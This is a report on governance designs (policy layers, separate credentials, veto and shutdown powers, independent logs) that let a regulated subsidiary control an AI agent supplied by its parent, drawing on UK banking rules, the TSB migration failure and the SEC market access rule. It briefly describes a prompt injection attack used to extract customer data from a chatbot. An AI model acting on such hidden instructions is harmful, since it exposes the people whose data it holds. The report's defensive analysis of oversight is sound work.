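# Technical designs that give a regulated subsidiary authority over an AI agent deployed by its parent

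## The corporate group, the licensed subsidiary and the parts of an AI agent

A corporate group is a set of legally separate companies under common ownership. The parent owns or controls the others, which are its subsidiaries. Some subsidiaries, such as banks, insurers, brokers, and electricity and water companies, need a licence to do business. A regulated subsidiary holds such a licence in its own name and answers to a public authority, its supervisor, for how it runs its business. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks.

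Corporate groups tend to buy or build technology once, at the parent or in a service company, and then use it throughout the group. Some now do the same with AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools through which they can act, for example by making a payment. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that a conventional program executes fixed instructions and a chatbot produces text that a person reviews and uses at will, whereas an agent plans a sequence of actions and carries them out itself. If a parent gives a chatbot a bad instruction, the subsidiary's employees can discard the answer, but an agent may make a payment before anyone at the subsidiary reviews it.

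Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Bank of Scotland, is a current example of a group that builds agents centrally. In May 2026 it launched Envoy, a platform on Google Cloud where its teams build agents. Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils Envoy* describes an internal marketplace where other teams can find, reuse and build on finished agents. Scottish Financial News' *Bank of Scotland deploys agentic AI to shield customers from fraud* reports that specialists in fraud, technology, data and risk used the platform to develop a fraud agent. During a customer's call, several agents check identity, analyse transactions and assess the risk of a scam, and staff can override the agents' suggestions.

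Staff make the final decisions there because the agents only make suggestions. Oversight is harder when an agent acts on the parent's instructions without waiting for staff, and the subsidiary must answer for the result. Supervisors do hold the licensed company responsible. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that, under Singapore's guidelines of 7 October 2026, a financial institution remains accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. Several technical designs could let a subsidiary limit, refuse, stop and inspect an agent that its parent supplies. No company appears to have published an account of using them all together, so the evidence comes from law, enforcement cases, product documentation and experiments on the separate parts.

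In some groups the law already keeps the subsidiary at a distance from its parent. Ring-fencing rules separate a licensed company's business from risks in the rest of its group. Parliament created such rules for UK banks in 2013, in response to the financial crisis of 2008–09, and they came into force on 1 January 2019. They apply to banks with more than £35bn of core deposits (those from individuals and small businesses), unless the banks do very little trading. A group covered by the rules must place its deposit-taking in a ring-fenced bank that is legally and financially separate from the investment bank. The PRA also requires operational separation, so the ring-fenced bank may not regularly take operational services from group companies outside the fence, unless the supplier is a dedicated service company. Banks have complained that even junior lawyers cannot work for both the ring-fenced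 bank and the rest of the group. In July 2026 the PRA's consultation paper *CP10/26* (2026) proposed to delete these limits, on the ground that newer rules on outsourcing and the continuity of critical services give similar protection. The PRA intends to settle the change in 2027. The ring-fenced bank would still have to deal with the rest of its group at arm's length, roughly as it would with an outside company.

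An agent that the parent builds and runs for a ring-fenced bank would probably count as an operational service under these rules, so deleting them would give the parent a more direct way to provide such agents. The PRA wrote the limits on shared services so that a bank would keep its services if another group company failed. Whether the bank can overrule its parent's instructions while both companies are financially sound is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on who holds each part of the agent.

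### The parts and their holders

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on agent security, divides an agent into a language model, a prompt specifying its role, a set of tools, and conventional software that passes messages between the model and the tools. For questions of corporate control, it helps to add credentials, hosting, filters and logs to this list, because a different company may control each one.

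No published survey seems to cover how corporate groups divide these parts. The closest source is the general responsibility tables in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. Those tables have a column for the application's developer and a single column for the organisation that uses it. The division below is inferred from those tables by treating the parent as the developer and the regulated subsidiary as the user.

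| Part | What it is | Usual holder | What the subsidiary usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model that produces the agent's next step | Model provider; the parent chooses the version | Nothing |
| Operator prompt | The standing instructions that the deploying company places before the agent's work begins | Parent | At most a passage of its own |
| Tools | Software functions through which the agent reads data or acts | Parent, for the connecting software | The ledger and payment system behind the tools |
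| Credentials | Secrets, keys or tokens by which the agent proves its identity to another system | Parent | The power to reject them at its own systems |
| Hosting | The computers on which the agent runs | Cloud company, in an account that the parent opened | A user's access |
| Filters | Software that screens text on its way into and out of the model | Model provider, cloud company and parent | Nothing |
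| Logs | Records of what the agent received and did | Model provider and parent | Its own payment records |

The model is the part of the agent furthest from the subsidiary. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, found that most of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers ran their own models. A parent that builds an agent therefore usually rents the model from another company, and the subsidiary receives it through the parent. The operator prompt is plain text, and anyone with permission to edit it can change what the agent does within minutes without touching any other software. This makes it the parent's most convenient means of controlling the agent.

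Tools differ in how much harm they can do. *Agent-Sentry* separates retrieval tools, which fetch data, from action tools, which have effects that outsiders can observe. A tool that reads a bank's cash balance is a retrieval tool, and one that submits a payment is an action tool. The subsidiary often has some control over action tools, because the accounts are its own and the payment system may be too (in some groups a shared service company runs it). How much control it has depends on the credentials. A payment system checks whether the key it receives is valid, but has no information about who wrote the prompt that led to the payment. If the parent issues the key and the bank's system accepts it without further conditions, the parent can in effect pay itself from the bank's accounts.

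An AI agent's parts are hosted in two places. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, assumes that the model's vendor hosts and logs the model, while the connecting software and the tools run on infrastructure that the deploying party controls and the vendor cannot see into. That infrastructure is commonly a cloud account. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the cloud company operates the underlying machines and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions. The customer is whoever holds the account. If the parent holds it, the parent's staff decide who gets access, and the root administrator, who has the highest administrative rights over the whole account structure, can override everyone below, including any administrators the subsidiary has appointed.

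Filters offer less protection here than their name suggests. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the application's developer accountable for the application's own safety systems. Such filters generally catch things like abusive language or leaked personal data. They would pass a payment order for an ordinary sum to a real company, whatever its effect on the bank's reserves, unless someone had written a rule to test for that effect.

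Logs are the most scattered part of an agent. According to CoSAI, a full record should include the agent's identity and session, every tool call with its parameters, the model's reasoning where available, messages between agents, human overrides, and attempts to cross a boundary. The subsidiary's own systems would normally capture only the payments that arrived. The parent and the model provider hold the rest, and the holders can easily change. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the analyst firm Securosis complained that one account-wide setting in Amazon's model service causes Anthropic, a model provider, to keep the prompts and outputs of certain models for 30 days, and that anyone with a suitable key can switch it on. If the parent owns the account, one of its employees could therefore send a subsidiary bank's data to a third company without the bank's knowledge.

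Memory and any adjustments a company makes to a rented model also shape an agent's behaviour, though neither has its own row. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists memory as a component, meaning the stored facts and past exchanges that the agent draws on later. Memory is normally kept wherever the agent is hosted. As an example of an adjusted model, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a financial-compliance application in which one agent summarises sensitive employee data while another fetches documents for it. The enterprise wrote the control logic and a small add-on to the model, and outsiders supplied the model itself. The agents also used a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. These components "jointly govern" the agents' behaviour, in the paper's words, though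 a single party rarely controls them all.

For such mixtures, CoSAI proposes the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its example is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, in this case to extract personal data from a customer chatbot. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks, and the cloud company for keeping customers' systems apart. The developer is accountable for the application's guardrails, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. This works fairly well when the four companies are unrelated. In a corporate group, the parent is the developer and arguably also the deploying organisation, because it decided on the deployment. But the subsidiary holds the licence and has the customers, so the group must settle which of the two counts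 as the deploying organisation before the principle can be applied.

### An invented bank

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A licensed bank belongs to a larger group and holds £420m of liquid assets, that is, cash and assets that it can quickly turn into cash. The bank has two rules of its own:

- Liquid assets must never fall below £400m.
- Payments of more than £5m a day to group companies need approval by a bank officer.

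The parent has built a treasury agent and runs it inside the bank. In the operator prompt, the parent instructs the agent to move all cash above £380m to the parent each evening. Groups often pool spare cash like this, and the instruction may be proper from the parent's side. Today the transfer is £420m − £380m = £40m.

The payment would leave the bank with £380m, which is £20m below its floor. It is also eight times what the bank may send to group companies in a day without an officer's approval, and no officer has approved it. Splitting the payment would not avoid the daily limit, which applies to the day's total. The bank is much too small to fall under the UK ring-fencing regime, so both limits are the bank's own.

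Suppose the group has divided the parts in the usual way and the bank's rules exist only in a written policy. That evening, the agent calls a retrieval tool and obtains the balance, £420m. The model, working from the operator prompt, subtracts £380m and produces a call to the payment tool to send £40m to the parent. The connecting software attaches the agent's credential and passes the order on. The bank's payment system finds the credential valid and pays. No person or program compares the result with £400m or checks for an officer's approval.

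Such an agent would be at about L4 on CoSAI's scale of autonomy, which runs from L0 to L5. At L4, an agent acts by itself within its domain and people handle only exceptions. CoSAI holds the application's developer and the provider of the agent platform jointly accountable for the agent's behaviour at this level, while the organisation using the agent remains accountable for the boundaries of autonomous operation and the means of intervening. Applied to the example, this makes the bank accountable for a boundary of £400m, but the parent has written £380m into the prompt. The parent's instruction requires the £40m payment, and the bank's rules forbid it. Which of them prevails depends on how the group has built the agent, particularly whether anything outside the prompt enforces the bank's rules.

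### Four designs and three ways they fail

One design is a policy layer, a set of rules owned by the subsidiary that limits what the agent may do, whoever instructs it. The rules can be in the model's instructions or in separate software that allows or refuses each tool call. A second design gives the agent its own cloud account and credentials, which the subsidiary administers so that the parent's staff do not have access by default. A third lets the subsidiary act without the parent's help to block a single proposed action or change before it takes effect (a veto), or to stop the whole agent or all its ability to act (a shutdown). In the fourth, the subsidiary keeps logs that the supervisor can read without asking the parent.

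Each of these can be in place on the day of approval and become ineffective later because the parent or one of its suppliers changes something else. A model update can alter how the agent responds to the same prompt and rules. Leon Staufer, who worked on the AI Agent Index, warns in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a safety regression in one widely used model could spread across hundreds of agents. Shared prompts carry a similar risk inside the group, since an edit the parent makes for one company reaches every company using the same prompt. The third failure is configuration drift. An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour apart from the task, including the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and filters. Drift is any difference between the configuration the subsidiary approved and the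 one that is running. For example, if the parent raised the agent's payment limit without telling the bank, the bank's file would still show the old limit.

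## Why a subsidiary that answers for a service needs to control it

Three premises support giving the licensed subsidiary its own controls over an agent that its parent supplies:

1. The licence holder answers for a service even when its own group supplies it.
2. It cannot answer for what it cannot see, limit or stop.
3. A power that works only through the parent fails when the parent's interests differ from the subsidiary's, or when the parent is failing.

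If all three hold, the subsidiary needs ways to see, limit and stop the agent that do not pass through the parent. The law largely settles who answers for the service. It is less obvious that answering for it requires control, or that the control must be independent of the parent. In its July 2026 proposal, the PRA makes a serious case that groups can share services safely without separating them.

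### Who answers for a service from inside the group

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB, a UK retail bank that it fined over a failed computer migration, explains that outsourcing rules apply even when the supplier belongs to the bank's own group. The bank must assess whether the group company has the ability, capacity, resources and organisation to do the work, and reassess this when circumstances change. The rules make small allowances for groups, such as letting a bank adopt its group's data protection policy if the policy is fit for the bank's purposes. But the PRA tells banks not to treat outsourcing within a group as inherently less risky than outsourcing to an independent supplier.

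The European Union takes much the same position in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a supplier in the same group should not automatically be considered less risky. Where the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and to provide a transition period if the firm leaves. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important technology suppliers directly, but Article 31 exempts suppliers that serve their own group. Supervisors therefore oversee a group's technology company mainly through the licensed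 firms that use it.

According to one of DORA's recitals, a firm may have more control over a supplier in its own group, and its risk assessment should take this into account. That is reasonable when a bank owns the supplier. But when the bank's parent owns the supplier, or is itself the supplier, the bank may well have less control than it would over an outside supplier, because it cannot credibly threaten to switch.

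These duties depend on how important the service is. The PRA notes that, at the time of the TSB case, its outsourcing rules covered functions critical to a bank's regulated business. An agent that drafts minutes would probably have fallen outside them. The invented bank's treasury agent can send away nearly a tenth of the bank's liquid assets in one evening, so the bank could hardly call it unimportant. Most agents in UK finance seem to have less freedom. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

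### TSB and its owner's IT companies

The best-documented case of a bank answering for its own group's technology involves a banking platform, not AI. After TSB left Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014, it kept renting its computer systems from Lloyds under a contract that could run until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected a financial return from moving TSB onto Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Two of Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, were to build a British version of Proteo, transfer the data of TSB's 5.2 million customers and then run the platform. TSB signed one contract with SABIS for the migration and another for running the service.

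Sabadell wanted to finish the migration by the end of 2017, and TSB planned backwards from that date. In September 2017, with the work well behind schedule, TSB decided to draw up a new plan. It acknowledged that the original target had been based on very little information. Nine days later, almost a month before its board approved the new plan, TSB announced publicly that it would migrate in early 2018.

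TSB also knew rather little about its supplier. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), the bank made no formal, comprehensive check at the outset of whether SABIS could deliver and run the platform. SABIS relied on 85 other companies for the work and had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors. TSB accepted configuration documents instead of insisting on design documents. The configuration documents could not show whether SABIS had built the infrastructure to the original design, and in February 2018 TSB decided that it did not need the full set of them.

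The missing documents made testing more important. The platform ran on two data centres at the same time so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but in the weeks before the migration it accepted a counter-proposal from SABIS to test only one. TSB's IT staff regarded this as a purely technical matter. They considered the risk that a full test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of skipping it. The PRA found that they made the decision informally, outside the bank's procedures, and did not document or escalate it.

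On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. It referred to similar confirmations received or expected from its own critical suppliers. All but one of these confirmations listed tasks or tests still to do, and both supervisors describe them as partly statements of intention or expectation. TSB did not ask SABIS for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. TSB's IT department nevertheless certified that SABIS was ready, in a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. The final test report arrived on the afternoon before the board met. According to the report, the tests of online and mobile banking had left out the two-centre arrangement, but this was not identified as a risk.

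TSB migrated over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Configuration errors across the two data centres caused some of the failures in online and mobile banking, and the FCA thinks the omitted test would probably have found the problem. TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform and depended on SABIS to repair the new one. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid about £32.7m in redress.

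SABIS built and ran the platform, but regulators fined TSB and its chief information officer at the time, Carlos Abarca. The FCA fined TSB £29.75m and the PRA fined it £18.9m, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA later fined Abarca £81,620. He had assured the board that SABIS was ready without making sure that TSB had obtained enough evidence from SABIS.

### Whether answering requires control

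A company can answer for a service it does not control, in the sense of paying when the service fails. TSB paid redress for faults in a platform that SABIS ran, and the law holds people liable for events outside their control in many other settings. If answering for a service meant only paying, a subsidiary could take an indemnity from its parent and would not need to control the agent.

Bank supervisors require more than payment. The PRA fined TSB for breaching its duties to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. A bank has to perform these duties before anything goes wrong, and it can do so only if it knows what its supplier is doing and can act on what it learns. An indemnity for the £40m would compensate the invented bank, but only after it had spent the night below its floor.

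TSB is a less convincing example of a bank that lacked the means of control, because its supervisors punished it largely for failing to use powers it had. It had contracts, and it could have demanded the documents and postponed the migration. The PRA comments that a good outsourcing agreement is not enough, because the bank's actual oversight has to match the contract. A subsidiary with excellent technical controls over an agent could fail in the same way, by approving whatever its parent sends.

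TSB's board could have delayed the migration, but it needed accurate information to use that power well. TSB always maintained that it would not migrate until it was ready, yet the IT department that told the board the platform was ready was relying on SABIS's letter. After that weekend, TSB could no longer call off the move and could only wait for SABIS to make repairs.

Both problems would come up far more often with an AI agent. TSB prepared for a single large change for more than two years, whereas a parent may edit an operator prompt every week. Each edit raises the question of readiness again, and the bank may not be told about it. The invented bank's parent might send a letter each quarter confirming that the agent respects all local limits. Even if the parent's staff sincerely believed this, the bank would still need to find out whether any software compares the evening's payment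 with the £400m floor.

### When the parent's interests differ, or the parent is failing

The PRA accepts that the commercial interests of TSB and its supplier were substantially aligned, so the case doesn't show what happens when a parent wants something its bank should refuse, as the invented bank's parent does. If that bank can stop the agent only by phoning the parent's treasury team, it must ask the team to suspend its own instruction on an evening when the team may have good reasons of its own for wanting the cash.

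US law has long treated this kind of conflict as a normal hazard of owning a bank. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate, including its parent, to 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, and requires collateral. If the invented bank were American and the evening transfer counted as a loan, the bank would need capital and surplus of at least £400m to lend £40m. Section 23B adds that dealings with affiliates, including payments for services, must be on terms at least as favourable to the bank as it could expect from an unrelated company. The parent cannot waive either section. But neither stops a payment unless a person or program checks the figures before the money leaves.

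The UK rules on services to ring-fenced banks mainly address the other danger, a parent or sister company that is failing. The PRA's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) reproduce the three rules:

- **Rule 9.1** is the limit on regular services from group companies outside the fence, with its allowance for dedicated service companies. It also makes an exception for access to payment systems and similar infrastructure.
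- **Rule 9.2** covers services that the bank needs for taking deposits. The contract must not let anyone end, suspend or materially alter them because of something that another group company does, fails to do or suffers financially.
- **Rule 9.3** relaxes rule 9.2 where one permitted supplier depends on another. The bank may agree that the first can reduce its service if the second gets into financial difficulty, as long as the bank takes reasonable steps to limit the risk and the supplier does its best to limit the effect.

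Rule 9.1 restricts the type of company that may supply the service, but it gives the bank no particular power over that company. A business like SABIS could qualify if it provided only services. TSB's troubles could therefore have happened even if the rule, which took effect in 2019, had already been in force.

The PRA's proposal to delete all three rules is the strongest official case that a bank can share services safely without structural separation. It relies mainly on the operational continuity in resolution regime, which permits sharing but controls it through contracts and planning. Resolution is the process by which the Bank of England manages a bank's failure so that its essential business can continue. A bank must identify its critical services, and its contracts must entitle it to keep receiving them during a resolution for as long as it pays, even if another group company is failing.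 It must also be able to arrange a transition, for example to another provider. A group company that supplies critical services must have access to liquid funds worth at least a sixth of its annual overheads, or two months' worth.

Under the operational resilience framework, a bank also identifies its important services, including any that depend on the group, decides how much disruption it can tolerate and tests whether it can stay within that limit. Under the outsourcing regime, it is expected to have a tested plan for leaving a material group supplier under stress. The PRA also expects the arm's-length rules, which would stay in place, to keep prices fair and make a group supplier easier to replace.

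This is a persuasive answer to the risk that a parent fails, because a service can outlast the supplier's owner if the contract is sound and the supplier has enough money to keep operating. Rule 9.1 also catches much harmless sharing because it applies regardless of a service's importance. The PRA acknowledges a loss of safety. It expects ring-fenced banks to become more dependent on the rest of their groups, and it concedes that the contractual protections could be unenforceable in unlikely circumstances, a risk that the Bank of England would manage through its planning powers.

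The proposal does much less for a bank whose parent is financially healthy but wants the wrong thing. A contract that guarantees an agent will keep running does not help a bank that needs to stop it. The continuity rule that would replace rule 9.2 also appears to be narrower. Rule 9.2 covers changes to a service that result from any act or omission of another group company, whatever its finances, while the continuity rule, as the PRA describes it, covers changes that result from financial deterioration or resolution. The PRA calls the two rules substantially similar, which is fair if the concern is a group in distress. But if a solvent parent tells the group's service company to rewrite the agent's instructions, rule 9.2 arguably covers the change today, at least for services connected with deposits. The continuity rule would not, because the change does not result from financial deterioration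 or resolution.

Arm's-length terms would not protect the hypothetical bank either. Even if the parent paid a market rate of interest on the £40m and posted good collateral, the bank would still be short of liquid assets.

The consultation closed on 14 October 2026, and the PRA does not appear to have published a final policy since. Existing legislation requires it to make rules about the supply of services to ring-fenced banks, so the outcome may depend partly on a Bill that would change some of the ring-fencing provisions. RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026), a defence and security think tank's commentary, notes that MPs gave the Bill its second reading on 10 November. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows it still in the House of Commons on 27 November.

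Meanwhile, the authorities are putting more weight on the kind of rules that would take over from Chapter 9. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) describes a joint consultation on managing cyber risk, including AI-related risks, which proposes no new rules. Just before the consultation was published, Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said the PRA would give operational and cyber resilience materially greater weight in its supervision.

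The need for control that survives a disagreement with the parent can be turned into five questions, which together make up a control test for any design:

- Can the subsidiary see what the agent does and how it is configured?
- Can it set limits on what the agent does?
- Can it stop the agent?
- Can it approve changes before they take effect?
- Can it prove all this to its supervisor without relying on the parent?

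The hypothetical bank has almost none of the five powers. It can see the £40m in its payment records only after the money has gone. The parent could promise all five powers in a contract, which would be useful, but if the parent's own staff had to carry out that promise, the bank would still have to telephone them whenever it wanted to use a power.

### Cost, expertise and the parent's own duties

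Separation adds to banks' costs. Banks told the PRA that the rules on shared services make them run duplicate functions, including IT and human resources, and buy from outsiders what another group company could have supplied. The PRA estimates that deleting the rules would save the five banking groups affected between £28m and £170m a year in total. It bases this on a Treasury estimate that ring-fencing as a whole costs between £560m and £1.7bn a year to operate, in today's prices, and attributes 5–10% of that to the shared services rules. The banks supplied no figures, and the PRA acknowledges significant uncertainty. A later estimate of the cost of ring-fencing suggests a saving towards the lower end of the range. Even £170m would be 0.7% of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses, which were £24.7bn in 2025.

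Most of that expense comes from duplication, and a subsidiary can control an agent without running a second one. The parent could build and operate a single treasury agent for the whole group, while the bank owns a rule in its own payment system that rejects any transfer that would leave the bank with less than £400m. This should cost far less than a separate platform, though there seem to be no published figures for such controls. Separate cloud accounts involve more duplication, because somebody has to administer each one. Cost is therefore a reason to choose carefully among the designs, but it does little to justify giving the subsidiary no control.

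Expertise is a harder problem. TSB had millions of customers, but its supervisors found that it had limited experience of overseeing a supplier on a project of that size. Many licensed firms are much smaller. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) summarises an FCA survey of corporate finance firms, which advise companies on deals and raising money. Of the 382 that replied, 64% had nine or fewer employees, and 63% had a compliance function that also did other work. These firms are not necessarily subsidiaries, but a small subsidiary would face the same shortage of expertise. About 90% of the respondents used outside help with compliance, and the FCA reminded them that responsibility stays with the firm's own senior manager, who has to understand the advice.

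A subsidiary in this position will be tempted to borrow experts from its parent, but then the parent is checking its own agent. The temptation depends on how much expertise a control requires. A bank officer can decide that liquid assets must not fall below £400m, or order an agent switched off, without knowing anything about machine learning. Judging whether a new version of the model will behave like the old one requires a specialist, so a small bank may have to pay an outside firm to do it or refuse updates it cannot assess. The PRA also warns against concentrating such knowledge in one person. TSB's board depended heavily on its chief information officer's assurance, and a small subsidiary with a single AI specialist would depend on that person at least as much.

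Parents also have duties that require them to intervene in their subsidiaries. A banking group's parent has to manage risk across the whole group. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a parent covered by the rules must apply its anti-money-laundering policies and controls to all its subsidiaries, and must arrange for the group to share information for that purpose. A subsidiary with an unrestricted right to switch off group software could switch off the agent that checks for suspicious payments. Sometimes the wrongdoing is in the subsidiary itself, and its managers should not be able to stop the parent from detecting it.

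UK supervisors can already pursue some individuals at the parent, because the rules on senior managers include a role for people at group level who influence a regulated firm. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports a PRA proposal under which people who exercise such influence without holding a prescribed role would also become senior managers, and the firm would have to notify the supervisor about them. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027. A group treasurer who might have to answer personally for the agent's prompt would have reason to write it more carefully. But personal liability takes effect only after the £40m has left the bank.

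The parent's duties are a good argument against giving the subsidiary sole control of everything the group runs, but they do not justify overruling the bank's limits on its own money. One workable division would let either company stop a payment or tighten a limit, but not loosen a limit set by the other. The parent could then block a suspicious payment that the bank would have allowed, and the bank could refuse the evening transfer. A separate rule would have to prevent the people being monitored from switching off the monitoring agent.

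Even this division leaves conflicts. If a sister company needed the £40m that night to avoid defaulting, the bank's refusal would protect its depositors but harm the group, and the default might then damage the bank too. Reasonable officers could decide either way. The bank's supervisor would probably expect the bank's own officers to make that decision, and to see the figures before the money moved.

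## A test of control taken from securities law

The bank's officers can make that decision only if they control the payment. Control means that the subsidiary's own staff can decide what the agent may do and put the decision into effect without anyone else's cooperation.

Several weaker arrangements resemble control. Accountability, as in TSB's case, only determines who is answerable afterwards. With consultation, the parent's treasurer would ask the invented bank for its opinion on the evening transfer and then decide. A contract would let the bank sue if the parent ignored the £400m floor, but the agent would still pay that night. A right to escalate would let the bank take the dispute to a group committee, where the parent makes the final decision. Consultation, contracts and escalation are useful, but under each of them the transfer goes ahead unless someone at the parent chooses to stop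 it.

US securities law has an unusually exact standard of control. The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires certain brokers to keep their risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control".

### The market access rule

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. If it belongs to an exchange or subscribes to an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not an exchange), it has market access, and it is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010 many brokers let customers such as hedge funds use the identifier to send orders to an exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. Some of these brokers did not check the orders first. In the release adopting its market access rule, the SEC (2010) cited an estimate that such "naked" access accounted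 for 38% of US stock trading. It also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720m in two minutes.

The invented bank is in much the same position as those brokers, because it answers for payments that nobody at the bank checks.

The rule requires a broker to apply automatic checks before an electronic order reaches the market. The financial checks reject orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They also reject apparent mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of an implausible size. The regulatory checks block, among other things, orders in securities that the customer may not trade. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker may not let an excessive order through and then try to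 cancel it, because the market might execute it first.

Control is direct if the broker's own staff can monitor these checks in real time, and exclusive if only they can adjust them. The SEC required both because a customer who controlled the checks would in effect be policing itself.

### What a broker may hand over

The staff answers cover the case closest to a corporate group, though they are not binding rules. In Question 10, the staff say that a broker providing market access to an affiliated broker cannot let the affiliate control its risk checks, so common ownership does not exempt the broker.

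Under questions 5 and 14, a broker may use technology from an outside supplier, even an exchange, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and its affiliates, and the broker alone controls the settings. A supplier with no shared ownership can still fail the independence requirement if it has a business relationship with the customer that could interfere with the supplier's work. The broker must investigate both the supplier's independence and the quality of the checks, and may not simply take the supplier's word for either.

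Whether a parent may supply the checks depends on whose orders its broker subsidiary is checking. If the parent trades through the broker, the parent is the customer, and the broker may not rely on checks that the parent designed, built or maintains. If the customers are outsiders, the parent is not their affiliate, so the rule appears to let it supply the software, provided that only the broker's staff can change the settings.

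Exclusive control has one narrow exception. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker-dealer, if that customer knows the ultimate investor better. For example, the customer may be better able to judge whether an investment suits its own clients. The broker must first investigate thoroughly and must assign the checks by written contract. The exception does not apply when the customer trades for its own account, and it never covers the financial checks. The broker that provides the access remains responsible for the result. By analogy, the invented bank might let its parent check customers' identities, but it could not hand over control of the £400m floor.

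The case of Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, shows how easily a firm can mistake assurances for control. According to the SEC's order (2014), about 50 Wedbush customers sent orders directly to the markets, and together they traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. About 80% of them used trading platforms that Wedbush did not own. Wedbush's staff could view the risk settings on these platforms, and many of the providers had assured it by email that it had direct and exclusive control of them. But customers could change the settings or switch them off, and sometimes did so without Wedbush's knowledge. Wedbush had no contract with the providers and kept no record of the settings, so it could not tell whether anyone had changed them. The SEC (2014) announced that Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid a $2.44m penalty. The quarterly letter from the invented bank's parent would be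 about as weak as those emails as evidence of control.

Brokers still make a version of this mistake. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokers, issued its 2026 oversight report. The report's chapter *Market Access Rule* describes firms that let an exchange or alternative trading system set their financial thresholds without their involvement. FINRA also found firms that lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, such as procedures to ensure that temporary changes expired. It does not say how many firms had these faults, so it is unclear how common they are. A corporate group could easily reproduce the first fault. If the parent supplies a payment check with a default limit and the subsidiary never replaces that limit, the subsidiary has a control but has not set the limit itself.

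UK law is similar on this point. Under the rules on *Direct Electronic Access*, the firm that provides access must be "solely entitled to set or modify" the limits, even if it uses controls from a third party or a trading venue.

### From brokers to other subsidiaries

The market access rule applies directly when a parent's agent sends orders for securities to a US exchange or alternative trading system through a broker-dealer subsidiary that has market access. According to the SEC staff, the checks must cover all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them. The rule does not cover futures, except futures on securities. It also does not cover a broker that reaches the market only through another broker, because the other broker then has the duty.

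The rule does not govern a bank's payments, an insurer's claims or a utility's equipment. This report extends it to such subsidiaries by analogy, without authority from the SEC. The argument is that a licensed firm answers for actions that someone else starts in its name, and whoever starts them may gain if the limits are loose. The analogy is weaker when a limit is not a number. Software can compare £380m with £400m, but no threshold can settle whether an insurer's agent has treated a claimant fairly.

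Each of the five questions in the control test corresponds to a duty in the rule, which also indicates how demanding the test should be:

| Question | The broker's duty | What the subsidiary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can it see? | Monitor the checks directly in real time and receive immediate reports of trades | Its own view of the agent's actions and configuration, not a summary from the parent |
| Can it set limits? | Set credit and capital limits in advance and be the only one to adjust them | Limits that it chose and that the parent cannot loosen |
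| Can it stop the agent? | Reject a bad order before it reaches the market | The ability to block one payment, or all of them, before the money leaves |
| Can it approve changes? | Examine upgrades to the checks and how suppliers install them | The ability to examine and refuse a change before it takes effect |
| Can it prove this? | Keep a written description of the checks, review them at least yearly and have the chief executive certify them | Its own records and tests, which do not depend on the parent's assurances |

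The control test is broader than the rule in one respect, because it also covers whether the subsidiary can see and approve changes to the agent itself. The rule gives the broker control only of its own checks. A hedge fund can rewrite its trading program every day without asking the broker, because the broker's checks apply whatever the program does. Control over changes matters most when limits cannot catch the harm, as with the insurer's claims. It matters less for a treasury agent that only moves cash, because a floor of £400m in the bank's own payment system would prevent the worst outcome even if the bank never saw the agent's prompt.

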